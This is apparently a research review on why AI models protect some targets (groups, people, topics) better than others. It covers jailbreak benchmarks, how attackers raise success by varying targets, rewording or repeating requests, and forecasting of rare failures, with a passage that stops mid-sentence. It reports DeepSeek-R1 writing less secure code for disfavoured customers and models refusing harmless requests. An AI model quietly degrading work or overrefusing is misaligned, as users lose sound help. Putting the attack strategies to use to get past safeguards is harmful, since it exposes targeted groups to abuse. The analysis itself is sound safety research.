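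The name can even affect work that has nothing to do with politics. For *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025), the cybersecurity company CrowdStrike gave DeepSeek-R1 50 programming tasks. It changed only the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before a user's request, to indicate whom the code was for. It ran every task five times with each of 121 versions of the prompt, one of which left this information out. When the prompt mentioned no customer or place, 19% of the code was vulnerable to attack. When it said the code was for an industrial control system based in Tibet, 27.2% had severe vulnerabilities.

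That is a relative increase of 43%, but the figure is uncertain. Each version of the prompt produced 250 answers. If the baseline also rests on 250, the 8.2-point gap is only about two standard errors, and with 120 versions to compare against the baseline, chance alone would probably produce a gap or two of that size. The overall pattern is better evidence. CrowdStrike found significantly less secure code when the prompt mentioned Tibet, the Uyghurs or Falun Gong (a religious movement banned in China), all sensitive subjects for the Chinese government, though it doesn't publish the rates for each. A smaller model trained on R1's answers often showed even larger differences. An AI judge scored the code and agreed with a human on about 91% of a sample of 85 answers.

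R1 also refused 45% of the requests to write code for Falun Gong, while Western models almost always wrote it. Its reasoning before these refusals often contained a detailed plan for the task. CrowdStrike ran the model's weights directly, so the refusals must have come from the model itself and not from an outside filter.

Strictly speaking, Tibet and Falun Gong aren't targets here, because the requests are harmless and the name only identifies the customer. But the test shows a limitation of p(t, e), which measures whether the model complies but not how well. Let q be the share of its answers that are sound. The chance of getting a sound answer is then p × q. With no customer named, and assuming no refusals, that chance is 81%. For Falun Gong, it can't exceed 55%, even if every program R1 wrote was flawless.

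Tests that use harmful requests should also distinguish between whether a model refuses and how well it complies. Suppose a model writes a vicious verse about Town A and a weak one about Town B. A tester who counts only refusals would wrongly conclude that the model protects both towns equally.

A poor answer can be hard to spot. In a follow-up test, CrowdStrike asked R1 for a complete web application for a Uyghur community, with user accounts and an administrator's page. The application ran and looked finished, but it never checked who was logged in, so anyone could open the administrator's page and read the users' data. A football fan club's website also had flaws, but they were much milder. This comparison is less controlled than the main test because the two requests differed in more than a name.

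### Lists of protected people

A service can also protect particular people by putting them on a list. The clearest measurements come from *Attack of the Voice Clones* (2024) by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group. The center tested six voice-cloning tools by trying to make eight politicians appear to say the same five false things, such as admitting to election fraud, so the tests within each tool differed mainly in the voice.

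ElevenLabs, one of the six tools, blocked all 25 clips of the five American and British politicians. It blocked none of the 15 clips of the three politicians from the European Union, and 14 of those clips were convincing. Whether it blocked a clip did not depend on which false statement the clip contained. Two other tools, Speechify and PlayHT, produced a convincing clip every time for all eight politicians.

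Another tool, Invideo AI, at first refused to produce a false bomb warning in two of the politicians' voices, but the Center for Countering Digital Hate got the clips by entering the same prompt again. A single refusal from Invideo AI was therefore weak evidence that a politician had lasting protection. ElevenLabs' consistent results look more like the effect of a fixed list of protected politicians.

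Those results are from May 2024. ElevenLabs has since expanded its protection and now blocks the voices of "hundreds" of candidates, officials, other political figures and celebrities, according to its *An update on our preparation for elections*. A list of that size still leaves out most politicians, since the US Congress and the European Parliament together have more than 1,200 members.

OpenAI's video app, Sora, treated living and dead people differently. The law review article *Forgiveness Before Permission* describes how OpenAI tightened its rules after living celebrities complained but still allowed depictions of dead ones, and users filled the app with videos of historical figures. In October 2025, the company paused depictions of Martin Luther King Jr. after his daughter objected that they were demeaning (Fortune, 2025). According to Engadget's *OpenAI suspends Sora depictions of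 Martin Luther King Jr*, OpenAI said that representatives of other historical figures could ask for the same. A dead person's protection therefore depended partly on having a representative to request it.

The policy had changed by March 2026, when OpenAI's *Creating with Sora safely* (2026) described measures to block all public figures except those who had lent their likeness through a consent feature, with no stated exception for the dead. OpenAI withdrew the app a month later. None of these accounts measured how often Sora refused requests for each person, so they are evidence of a difference in policy, not in results as in the voice-cloning test.

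For image generation, OpenAI chose an opt-out list for public figures. *Thoughts on setting policy for new AI capabilities* explains this as a way to avoid deciding who is "important enough" to protect. The list does avoid that decision, but it protects only the people who know about it and use it.

### Subject areas

Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026), in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, compared eleven categories of hazard. MLCommons is an industry consortium that publishes benchmarks. The test used eight open-weight models, from small ones such as Gemma 3N to large ones such as DeepSeek-V4-Pro, and 24 prompts per category. Each model received the prompts first in plain form and then in versions disguised by jailbreaks. The table shows the share of unsafe responses in six of the categories:

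| Category | Plain prompts | Under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Violent crimes | 1.56% | 16.67% |
| Indiscriminate weapons | 3.65% | 17.85% |
| Child sexual exploitation | 5.21% | 14.78% |
| Intellectual property | 14.06% | 22.66% |
| Hate | 17.71% | 21.79% |
| Sexual content | 20.31% | 17.67% |

The eleven categories span almost 19 points on plain prompts but only 8 under attack. In log-odds, the distance between the highest and lowest categories fell from about 2.8 to about 0.5, so most of the models' extra caution about violent crimes disappeared when the request was disguised. The earlier example of the two towns assumed that a disguise leaves a model's extra caution unchanged, which can't be true here.

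Maple and colleagues offer the plausible explanation that the disguise keeps a model from recognizing the request. The categories that models refuse most reliably when asked plainly can therefore lose the most protection. A disguised insult, however, usually still has to name the group it insults.

Errors by the AI judges may also have narrowed the range. In a set of responses with human labels, the judges flagged 37.9% of the safe responses as unsafe and missed 16.4% of the unsafe ones. Their false alarm rate must have been lower across the whole benchmark, because otherwise every category would have shown an unsafe rate of at least 37.9%, and the highest was 22.66%. Their actual error rate there is unknown. If false alarms were common under attack and spread evenly over the categories, they would have made the categories' rates more similar.

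The low figures for plain prompts are also unreliable. Each category's figure is based on 192 responses (eight models answering 24 prompts), so 1.56% means three unsafe responses. The prompts were not a random sample either. Maple and colleagues kept only prompts for which at least two of twelve models had given an unsafe response in an earlier screening, a rate of at least 17%. Only three of the 192 responses to the violent-crime prompts were then unsafe, which suggests that the screening used weaker models or that its judges had wrongly flagged many safe responses.

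Developers' own figures can have the same weakness. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* (2026) reports how often its image service showed an unsafe picture in response to prompts designed to produce one. For the main model, the rate was 0% for extremism and 2.86% for violent and nonviolent wrongdoing. The percentages for extremism are consistent with a set of only 39 prompts. If the test used 39 prompts, a system that fails on 7% of such prompts would still have about a 6% chance of showing no failures.

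The same figures suggest that different layers prevent harmful pictures in different subject areas. The safeguards blocked 89.1% of sexual prompts and only 10.4% ended in a safe picture, compared with 87.7% of hate prompts. Of the prompts that didn't end in a safe picture, the safeguards stopped 99.4% in the sexual category and about 78% in the wrongdoing category. OpenAI used different prompts for each category, so the wrongdoing prompts may simply have been harder to recognize.

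This problem affects every comparison between hazard categories. Prompts from two categories, such as defamation and weapons, share no template, so they are not counterfactual pairs. A difference between the categories' rates could come from the subject, the type of task, how blunt the prompts are, or how the tester chose them.

Scoring also differs across subject areas. In the MLCommons benchmark, a response to a hate prompt can count as unsafe because it contains hateful text that someone could post, even without instructions. A response about weapons can count as unsafe because it gives specific, usable help. In both categories, treating the harmful act as acceptable is also enough. For sexual content and privacy, only the sexual or private material itself makes a response unsafe.

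Testers who judge insults and technical instructions by whether the model went along with the request will overstate the danger in technical subjects compared with abuse. Technical instructions work only if they are correct, and checking that may take an expert or an experiment. A confident but wrong answer about weapons can therefore look like a serious failure of the safeguards while being no use to anyone. An insult doesn't need this check, because it works as soon as it is written and any reader can recognize it.

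The definition of a successful jailbreak can affect the measured success rate far more than the subject of the request. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) tested eight kinds of jailbreak on three small open-weight models. One kind translated the requests into languages such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic. It succeeded 96.0% of the time if success meant a reply without any of the usual refusal phrases, and 2.7% of the time if an AI judge had to find the reply specific and convincing. For one model, 31 of the 50 replies the researchers reviewed had just translated the request back into English. Even the AI judge didn't check whether the instructions in a reply would work.

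## Why are some targets better protected than others?

There are four main explanations. The developer's training data may contain more attacks on some targets than on others. The model may have learned to react to certain names instead of to the harm in a request. The developer may have chosen to protect some targets more. Or requests about some targets may really be worse, more likely to lead to harm, or illegal. Their predictions differ:

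| Explanation | Targets with the least protection | Harmless text about well-protected targets |
|---|---|---|
| Uneven training data | Those with few training examples | No clear prediction |
| Word-level shortcuts | Those whose names rarely occur in refused examples | The model often refuses it |
| Written policy | Those outside the developer's rules | The model answers it |
| Real differences | Those for which the harm is smaller, less likely or legal | The model answers it |

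Several of these explanations can apply to the same gap. If a policy singles out racial abuse, the developer will probably collect more examples of it, and a model trained on those examples may learn to associate racial terms with refusing.

### Uneven training data

The most direct evidence comes from hate speech detectors, which are older and simpler systems that only label text as hateful or not. *Reducing Target Group Bias in Hate Speech Detectors* (Shah, Wang and colleagues, 2021) describes one trained from BERT, a small language model from 2018. The detector correctly labeled 43% of the test texts about gay men and 85% of those about South Asians (86% in the paper's table). Its worst result was 41%, for Black women.

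Shah and colleagues also varied the number of training examples about Black people, and the detector's performance on that group rose as they added more. This is better evidence that the number of examples matters than a comparison between groups, which differ in many other ways.

Groups with more training examples did not always have higher detection accuracy. The detector reached 73% accuracy on texts about women with 1,652 training examples, and 86% on texts about South Asians with only 274. Shah and colleagues propose differences in style as a second cause. People insult different groups in different words, so examples about one group may teach a detector little about another. They measured this by counting how many of the most frequent words in texts about each group were also frequent in the rest of the data. The overlap was 0.79 for Black people and 0.45 for Black women.

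The paper calls style a strong factor, which overstates its evidence. Across the 15 groups in its table, accuracy has a rank correlation of about 0.41 with word overlap and 0.36 with the number of examples. With so few groups, chance could easily produce either correlation. The table also includes any group with at least 25 test texts, and an accuracy of 43% on 25 texts has a margin of error of about 19 percentage points.

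A second collection of hateful text, HateXplain, produced a very different ranking. A BERT detector trained and tested on it correctly classified 57% of the texts about Jewish people and 76% of those about gay people, compared with 83% and 67% in the first collection. The choice of data evidently matters a lot, though the test texts changed along with the training texts.

Adding examples is one remedy, and redesigning the detector is another. Shah and colleagues made the detector judge whether each word was hateful in its context. With the same training data, accuracy rose from 43% to 57% for gay men and from 41% to 59% for Black women, but fell by four percentage points for both South Asians and Hispanic people.

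Chatbots don't necessarily share the detector's weaknesses. The detector did worst on the two groups that combine two identities, but Khorramrouz and Levy found that combining identities did not easily get past a chatbot's protection. A chatbot learns a lot about social groups before its refusal training starts, which may help it recognize abuse that the refusal examples don't cover. Brito and colleagues' training experiment improved defenses even for a group left out of the data, which also suggests that a group can gain protection without examples of its own.

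### Word-level shortcuts

If the training examples of refusals often name Group A, the model may learn to refuse based on the name itself. It would then refuse harmless requests about Group A and miss abuse of Group B, whose name rarely appeared in those examples.

Hate-speech classifiers had this problem years before chatbots. In *On Transferability of Bias Mitigation Effects in Language Model Fine-Tuning*, Jin, Barbieri and colleagues (2020) describe classifiers that flag sentences such as "I am a Muslim". The researchers tested their own classifiers on 25,000 harmless newspaper sentences, each naming one of 25 groups. An ordinary classifier correctly recognized about 69% of them as harmless on average, though this figure varied widely between training runs. One trained to rely less on the groups' names recognized 84%. Both detected actual hate speech about equally well, so relying on the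 names had caused many of the false alarms while contributing little to detection.

Xue and colleagues showed how refusal training can create such shortcuts in a language model. They removed the harmful part of harmful training requests, leaving ordinary requests such as how to get documents out of a filing cabinet legally. A version of Llama 3 without safety training refused 3.6% of these. After training on a mixture of refusals and helpful answers, it refused 71%. As they reworded the harmless requests to be less and less like the training examples, the refusal rate fell steadily to 45%. The training data caused the shortcut here, so the two explanations are hard to separate. But the cues they describe are everyday actions and phrases, not the names of groups.

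*Which Words a Model Fears* (Zhang, Zandsalimy and Sushmita, 2026) measured how much single words affect refusals in eight open-weight models with up to 27 billion parameters. In harmless prompts that a model had refused, replacing one important word with a synonym lowered the refusal rate by 3 to 28 percentage points, depending on the model, while replacing an unimportant word changed it by at most 2. In harmful prompts, replacing the most important word lowered the rate by 8 to 23 points, so word choice explains only part of those refusals.

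Zhang and colleagues also took prompts that all eight models had answered and added an unrelated word for something harmful. Refusal rates rose by 10 to 49 percentage points. The models may have been reacting to the word alone, but the word may also have changed what the request seemed to ask for. In a related test on one model, the model treated the added word as part of the request in 98.6% of its refusals. The synonym test is therefore better evidence for a shortcut, because it keeps the meaning roughly the same.

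None of these experiments replaced one group with another. Slurs were among the words that increased refusals the most, but a slur, unlike a neutral group name, is itself a sign of hatred.

*Analyzing Bias in False Refusal Behavior of Large Language Models* (2026) tested whether nine models would help with a harmless task, rewriting hateful text to make it inoffensive. Mixtral refused to rewrite 3.7% of the texts in one collection and 32.5% of those in HateXplain, which names social groups much more often. The collections also differ in other ways, so the group names may not fully explain the gap.

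GPT-5.2's refusals in *Cross-Lingual Bias in Large Language Models* are more telling because they occurred in English but never in Swahili. The prompts were unfinished sentences, and the model also refused 11.8% of those about an "Asian person" and 8.9% of those about a "Jewish person". Some of the sentences, such as "A ___ is known for...", invite a stereotype, so refusing to finish them isn't absurd. But a stereotype is just as harmful in Swahili, which counts against severity as the explanation. The model may have been reacting to English words, or it may have had too little refusal training in Swahili.

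A model can also recognize harm equally well in two cases and still refuse one more often than the other. *Decided Upstream, Written Late* (2026) examined a multilingual model's internal activity in English and several Indian languages. The model's middle layers detected harm similarly across languages, but it refused more often in some languages than in others. The internal change that accompanied a refusal came later and was nearly unrelated to the signal for harm. The study didn't test whether the same is true of requests aimed at different groups. If it is, a model that already recognizes abuse of a poorly protected group might still need better training in when to refuse.

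### Written policy

Developers' published rules name some kinds of targets and leave out others. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* prohibits discrimination based on protected attributes, including "race, ethnicity, religion, national origin, gender, sexual orientation, caste, or disability". Wealth, profession and political opinion aren't on the list, but a separate rule bars users from bullying or harassing any individual. The policy is for customers, so it doesn't show how Anthropic trains its models.

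OpenAI's *Create moderation*, a documentation page for its moderation service, gives almost the same list in its definition of hate. It adds that "[h]ateful content aimed at non-protected groups (e.g., chess players) is harassment." The service can therefore flag an insult to chess players as harassment, and testers who look only at the hate score will underestimate how well chess players are protected.

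These lists fit some of the gaps between kinds of groups. In Fasching and Lelkes's test, hateful sentences about social class and education scored much lower than those about race, gender and sexual orientation, and neither company's list includes class or education.

The lists explain gaps within a category much less well, because they name attributes rather than particular groups. A rule about sexual orientation covers straight people as much as gay people, yet Khorramrouz and Levy found that heterosexual people had the least protection of any orientation in every model. A rule about gender covers men, but OpenAI's 2023 moderation system gave higher hate scores to insults about women than to insults about men. If policy caused these gaps, the cause must lie outside the published rules, such as in internal instructions or the examples staff chose to illustrate a rule.

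Both companies also list disability, but Brito and colleagues found that disabled people were among the groups least protected against jailbreaks. Most of the models they tested came from other developers. A rule can say that a group deserves protection even when training fails to provide it.

Companies may also want to protect themselves. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which describes how the company wants its models to behave, lists protecting OpenAI "from legal and reputational harm" as a goal. That goal could lead to stronger protection for people who are likely to sue or attract press coverage. According to OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), the goals in the Model Spec's preamble aren't direct instructions to the model. They could still influence which rules the company writes. An early 2025 version, quoted in thezvi's *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, had a rule headed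 "Avoid hateful content directed at protected groups".

Policy is most convincing as an explanation when a service always blocks some named people and never blocks others, as ElevenLabs did with politicians' voices. Legal risk explains the Oversight Board's results on political criticism less well, because local law poorly predicted refusals about individual leaders.

### Real differences between targets

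Sometimes the target changes whether a request is acceptable. Anthropic bans searching a computer system for weaknesses without the owner's authorization, but it allows security testing on "systems you own or operate". The technical steps may be identical for a user's own server and a hospital's. A model that helps with the user's server and refuses to help with the hospital's is following the rule, although it usually can't check who owns the server.

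The target also affects how likely a request is to lead to harm. A user could send a threatening letter to a named neighbor but not to a cartoon villain.

For social groups, the best evidence that models respond to differences in severity comes from the joke requests that Kim and colleagues tested. Four models refused an average of 52% of requests for a software engineer's joke about a janitor, compared with 22% of requests for a janitor's joke about a software engineer. With a lawyer in place of the software engineer, the figures were 47% and 20%. Profession isn't on Anthropic's or OpenAI's list of protected characteristics, so the lists don't explain these gaps. The pattern fits a common view that mocking people with less power, which Kim and colleagues call "punching down", is worse.

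But these requests changed the speaker as well as the target. Naming a janitor as the speaker lowered the refusal rate by an average of 15.4 percentage points compared with requests that named only a target. This could explain about half of the 30-point gap between software engineers and janitors. The remaining 15 points, perhaps, would come from the change of target and from the effect of naming a software engineer as the speaker.

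The models may also have learned from human writing that jokes about poor or low-status people tend to draw criticism, and may apply that pattern instead of judging the severity of each joke. If so, their refusals would match a real difference in severity when the joke is cruel, but they might also refuse a gentle joke that would hurt nobody.

### What a model's internal activity can add

Interpretability research, which studies what happens inside a model, could show whether refusal depends on the harmful action, the target or both. A model represents each prompt as long lists of numbers. Researchers can compute a "refusal direction" by averaging these numbers over harmful prompts and subtracting the average over harmless ones. Adding this direction to the model's internal state makes the model refuse more often, and subtracting it makes the model refuse less often.

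Suppose the strength of the refusal signal is a sum:

s(a, e) = b + A(a) + E(e) + I(a, e)

Here b is a baseline, A is the effect of the action, E is the effect of the target, and I is any extra effect of that particular combination. To separate these effects, a researcher has to test each action with each target. Consider two invented models that refuse whenever the signal exceeds 7:

| | Describe Town A | Describe Town B | Insult Town A | Insult Town B |
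|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model with a name shortcut | 4 | 1 | 9 | 6 |
| Model that judges severity | 1 | 1 | 9 | 6 |

Both models refuse to insult Town A and agree to insult Town B, so they give the same replies to these four prompts, but their internal signals differ. In the first model, the name "Town A" adds 3 to the signal for any request. In the second, it adds 3 only when the request is for an insult. Uneven training data could produce either pattern.

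In *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models*, Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa (2026) split harmful instructions into an action and an object, which is roughly what the request is aimed at. They replaced both with harmless ones and kept the rest of the sentence. For example, a request for a tutorial on picking a front-door lock became a request for a tutorial on drafting a weekly meal plan. They calculated the refusal direction from 64 pairs of harmful and harmless instructions and tested it on 128 others, mainly with Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model.

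The direction found from the matched pairs affected refusals more than one found the usual way, by comparing harmful and harmless prompts from unrelated collections. Random directions had no clear effect. The model's internal states for harmful and harmless instructions differed most in its middle layers, roughly where pushing along the direction worked best. So the model's refusals depend on what goes in the two blanks. But Itai and colleagues always changed both blanks together, so they measured only the combined effect of A, E and I in the formula and can't tell which blank matters more.

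Zhang and colleagues separated the effects of two parts of a prompt, though they varied added words instead of targets. They combined 96 prompts with 24 pairs of words, one harmful and one neutral, and measured how much the internal state of one Qwen model changed when the harmful word replaced the neutral one. About 30% of the change (measured as squared distance) was common to all prompts and words, 32% depended on the prompt, 15% on the word and 23% on the combination. Different harmful words had a similar effect inside the model, but the size and nature of that effect depended heavily on the rest of the request. The same design with actions and social groups would test the name shortcut directly.

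The reason may vary from model to model. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) compared four models and found that refusal followed harm in two of them and broader moral content in a third, while the result for the fourth was unclear. A model that reacts to moral content in general might refuse harmless requests about a group because people often discuss that group in moral terms.

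Models may also use partly separate refusal signals for different subjects. Joad and colleagues (2026), as described by Itai and colleagues, found different refusal directions for hate speech, help with crime and unqualified advice. Pushing along any of these directions affected refusal in similar ways, which suggests that the categories share a mechanism but each has additional parts of its own. Differences in those parts could make one subject better protected than another.

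### Evidence that fits several explanations

In the group studies, minorities are most often better protected than majorities, which fits all four explanations. Abuse of minorities may be more common in the training data, minority names may have become triggers, developers may have had minorities in mind when they wrote their rules, and abuse may do minorities more damage.

Comparing models gives weak evidence about whether severity causes the gaps. If it does, models from different developers should rank targets similarly. Consistent with this, four of the five models that Kim and colleagues tested refused jokes by wealthy people about poor people much more often than the reverse. But models from different developers also learn from much of the same public writing, which could explain the agreement instead.

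Disagreement is more informative, because severity alone doesn't explain why abuse of disabled people ranked at the top in Rozado's moderation test but near the bottom in the jailbreak tests. The difference could come from the systems' training or from the tests themselves, since Rozado's test used blunt insults while the jailbreak tests used disguised requests. Zhang and colleagues found that the eight models they tested shared 60 of the words in the top 1% for raising refusals, but the rank correlations between the models' full lists ranged from 0.29 to 0.81.

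Outsiders can't determine why a commercial model protects some targets better than others, because developers don't publish their refusal training data. Testers can check whether a model refuses harmless text about a group, or whether a gap in protection disappears in another language, and the results can make some explanations less likely. But they can't count how many refused examples named each group, or remove some of those examples and retrain the model. Researchers can inspect the internal signals of open-weight models, but most developers of these models also withhold the training data. The developer of OLMo, one of the four models in *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, does publish it, so researchers could change the number of examples about one group, retrain the model and see whether that group's protection changes.

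## What does an attacker gain by varying the target?

Varying the target helps an attacker only if the model protects some targets less well than others. If it does, an attacker who doesn't care whom the harmful text is about is more likely to get some by trying different targets, and can get it with much less effort after finding out which target is poorly protected. An attacker who wants text about a specific, well-protected target benefits only if they can adapt text about a less protected one.

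### The chance of at least one success

Suppose a person sends one template with K different targets, once each, and the model's replies are independent of one another. The model declines target i with probability 1 − pᵢ, so it declines all of them with probability (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − p_K). The chance of at least one success is therefore

P = 1 − ∏(1 − pᵢ)

For a given mean, P is lowest when every slot has the same rate. If two slots have rates m + d and m − d, the chance that both fail is (1 − m − d)(1 − m + d) = (1 − m)² − d², which is largest when d is zero. With more slots, the same argument applies to any two whose rates differ.

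In an example using the insulting-verse template with 40 invented towns, the model complies 1% of the time for 38 towns and 40% of the time for the other two, so the mean is 2.95%. An attacker who sends one request about each town has a 75.4% chance of getting at least one verse (1 − 0.99³⁸ × 0.6²). If every town had a rate of 2.95%, the chance would be 69.8% (1 − 0.9705⁴⁰). The difference is less than six points, and the expected number of verses is 1.18 in both cases.

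That comparison understates what the search achieves, because it assumes that the person varies the target in both cases. The alternative is to pick one town at random and ask about it 40 times:

| 40 requests | Two weak towns | All towns equal |
|---|---|---|
| One random town, 40 times | 36.4% | 69.8% |
| 40 towns, once each | 75.4% | 69.8% |

If the model is equally likely to refuse whichever town is named, changing the town gains the attacker nothing over repeating the request. If the model is less likely to refuse for two of the towns, changing the town doubles the chance of success, because an attacker who sticks to one town will usually have picked one of the others.

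The attacker gains more after the first pass. If any requests succeeded, there is an 85% chance that at least one of them named a weak town, and a few repeats will usually show which town it was. From then on, the attacker needs an average of 2.5 requests per verse, compared with 34 if every town had a rate of 2.95%. Another 160 requests would produce about 64 verses instead of about 5.

Uneven protection hinders an attacker who needs a particular town. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) takes the chance of succeeding within k attempts at a single prompt, 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ, where p is the chance that one attempt succeeds, and averages it over many prompts. In jailbreak attempts on 159 harmful prompts, the chance that every attempt failed shrank exponentially on each prompt as attempts increased. For most models, the average over prompts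 shrank much more slowly, because attempts kept failing on a few prompts with tiny success rates. The exception was Llama 3 8B, for which the attack succeeded on every prompt within the available number of attempts.

The same thing happens with the towns. After 100 requests about one randomly chosen town, the attacker's chance of success is 95% if all towns are equal, but only 65% if two are weak and 38 are strong.

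### When the attempts aren't independent

A chatbot's random choices in separate conversations are close to independent, so the formula works if someone knows the rate for every slot of a template, but in practice nobody does. An unfamiliar template may be one that the model refuses for every town, in which case the fortieth attempt is no more likely to succeed than the first.

Suppose one template in ten succeeds 29.5% of the time for every town and the other nine never succeed. The average rate is still 2.95%, but trying 40 towns with one template now gives only about a 10% chance of success, because the template is usually one that never works. After ten failures, the chance that the template is a good one has fallen from 10% to about 0.3%, so an attacker would do better to change the template than the town.

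However the slots depend on one another, P is at least the highest single rate and at most the sum of the rates (or 1, if the sum exceeds 1). The minimum is therefore 40% with the two weak towns, but only 2.95% with 40 equal towns.

In real models, refusals of the same template for different nationalities are strongly correlated. Khorramrouz and Levy had people label replies, and about 86% were full refusals. If each reply had independently been a refusal with that probability, a model would have refused about 34 of the 800 templates for all 21 nationalities. The actual counts ranged from 292 to 446 across models. The comparison is rough because the 86% combines all models and groups, but that can't explain such a large gap. For many templates, an attacker would have gained nothing by changing the nationality.

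Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, model attempts that share an unknown success rate. They assume that each prompt's rate comes from a beta distribution, which covers values between 0 and 1 and has two shape parameters, α and β, and a mean of α / (α + β). For large N, the average chance that all N attempts fail shrinks in proportion to N^(−α).

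One simulation uses α = 0.4 and β = 4, which gives a mean success rate of 9.1%. If each of 100 attempts had an independent 9.1% chance of success, all of them would fail about 7 times in 100,000. If all 100 attempts go to one prompt with an unknown success rate, they all fail about 26% of the time. After 100 failures, the expected success rate for that prompt drops to 0.4%, while a success on the first attempt raises it to about 26%.

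From 100 attempts per prompt, Feng and colleagues' method predicted the success rate after 1,000 attempts with an average error of 1.66 percentage points (1.25 in their introduction), compared with 12.04 for a simpler method. They also found that the first attempt can be a poor guide to the rest. Against GPT-4.1-mini, one jailbreak method succeeded less often than another on the first try but had overtaken it by the fifteenth.

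### Forecasting failures that tests are too small to find

A developer can't try every target in every template, so the highest compliance rates will probably be among the combinations it never tested. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, try to estimate those rates from a small test. They start from a prompt's "elicitation probability", which for a harmful request is p(t, e). If each of n prompts gets one reply, the chance of at least one failure is 1 − ∏(1 − pᵢ), where pᵢ is the elicitation probability of prompt i. They call this aggregate risk, and it can be high even when every pᵢ is low. Ten thousand prompts with a rate of 0.05% each will produce at least one failure 99% of the time.

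To forecast the highest rate, they convert each p into a score, ψ = −log(−log p), and look at the ten highest scores in the test. On this scale, the top scores often rise along a straight line, increasing by the same amount each time the number of prompts grows tenfold. Suppose one prompt in 100 has a score of at least −1.5 (a rate of 1.1%) and one in 1,000 has a score of at least −1.0 (6.6%). Extending the line gives −0.5 (19%) for one in 10,000 and 0 (37%) for one in 100,000.

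Jones and colleagues tested this by having a Claude model write requests for information about 19 dangerous substances and sending them to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the corresponding base models. They used at most 1,000 requests to forecast the highest rate of harmful output that any of up to 90,000 requests would produce. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true rate 72% of the time. It was too low 34% of the time, while a simpler method's forecast was too low 72% of the time. The average error was a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have been off by much more than that. To save time, they mostly measured the probability that the model would produce one specific harmful sentence, which is lower than the probability that it would give a harmful answer of any kind.

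The method assumes that the test prompts and later prompts come from the same distribution, and that the test includes the kinds of prompt that will turn out worst. Target substitution can easily violate the second assumption. A tester who tries ten of the 40 towns at random has a 56% chance of missing both weak towns. All ten will then have a rate of 1%, and extrapolating from them can't predict a rate of 40%.

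Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, show mathematically how a missing kind of input makes the forecast too low. They also built an example in which a language model had to keep a password secret and 0.32% of the prompts were of an especially effective kind. A test of 44 prompts usually contained none of these, while a deployment of 891 usually contained at least one. They argue that no forecasting method can work from common inputs alone if those inputs reveal little about the rare ones. Their remedy is to train the model so that its worst failures follow the forecast's line, which cut the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60 in the password example.

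They found the same bias on real prompts. Using user messages marked as toxic, they forecast the highest probability that a model's reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models they tried, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters. An offensive first word is a crude measure of harm, but toxic messages from real users are closer to hateful requests about groups than the chemistry and biology requests are. Forecasts of low risk for hateful content therefore deserve particular suspicion.

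The estimate of p for each prompt is another source of error. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) sent 313 undisguised harmful requests to five open-weight models, 10,000 times each. When Llama 3.1 8B gave only its single most likely answer, it answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully. When it gave 10,000 random answers to each request, at least one was harmful for 74% of the requests. For Olmo 3 7B, the figures were 0.3% and 17.9%.

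An AI judge decided which answers were harmful. With 10,000 answers per request, a judge that wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000 would flag at least one for 63% of the requests. Olmo's result limits how much false alarms can explain, since the judge's false alarm rate on Olmo's answers can't have been much above one in 50,000, though it could have been higher on Llama's.

Generating ten thousand answers per prompt takes too much computation for routine testing, so Angell and colleagues use importance sampling. They alter the model's internal activity to make a less safe version, collect its answers, and weight each harmful answer by the original model's probability of writing it divided by the altered version's probability. This gave similar estimates with 10 to 20 times fewer answers. The method requires access to the model's weights, so only the developer can use it on a closed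 model.

Angell and colleagues also had Grok 3 reword 309 of the requests in 25 ways each, without attempting a jailbreak. For one request about spreading xenophobia, Qwen2.5-7B's rate of harmful answers was 0.02% with the original wording and 45% with the worst rewording. Few of the differences between groups in tests with fixed wording are nearly that large. For many requests, an attacker may gain more by rephrasing than by changing the target.

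Their forecasts for unseen prompts were accurate, but the test was easy. They apparently split the rewordings randomly between a test set and a deployment set, so nearly every original request had versions in both. The equivalent for target substitution would be forecasting results for new phrasings about towns already tested, but the danger comes from towns nobody has tested.

Sampling ordinary conversations won't find such a town either. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes replaying past ChatGPT conversations with a new model to estimate how often it will misbehave. The estimates were typically off by a factor of 1.5, but the method can't measure behavior that occurs in fewer than one in 200,000 messages. If users request abuse of a certain small group in one message per million, and the model complies 40% of the time, the failure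 occurs once in 2.5 million messages. Someone looking for it might need only a few dozen messages.

Automated red-teaming has the reverse problem. It finds severe failures by favoring prompts that cause them, so it doesn't show how common they are, as Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) point out in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*. Their method estimates this by moving through levels of severity. If one prompt in ten reaches the first of four levels, and one in ten of the prompts at each level reaches the next, the most severe behavior has a probability of one in 10,000. They needed as few as 200 replies and no access to the model's internals, but they studied overlong and repetitive replies, not harmful ones. The probabilities also apply to artificial prompts, generated with the help of another model's vocabulary, so they don't predict how often real users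 will see the behavior.

### Reporting more than one success rate

Papers on jailbreaks tend to report the success rate of an attack's best version, whereas safety reports tend to average over targets. Maple, Kumar and Tapwal (2026), in *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough*, argue that jailbreak papers should report the whole distribution. They propose two summary measures:

- the variant sensitivity measure, (best − mean) / best, which is 0 when all versions of an attack work equally well and close to 1 when only one works
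- union coverage, the share of harmful prompts for which at least one version succeeds

They tested 100 harmful prompts with two attacks. In one, a second AI model keeps revising the prompt, following one of three strategies. The other hides the request in a code, with 36 combinations of settings. The last column below is a calculation of what union coverage would be if the versions succeeded independently of one another, at the rates that the paper reports:

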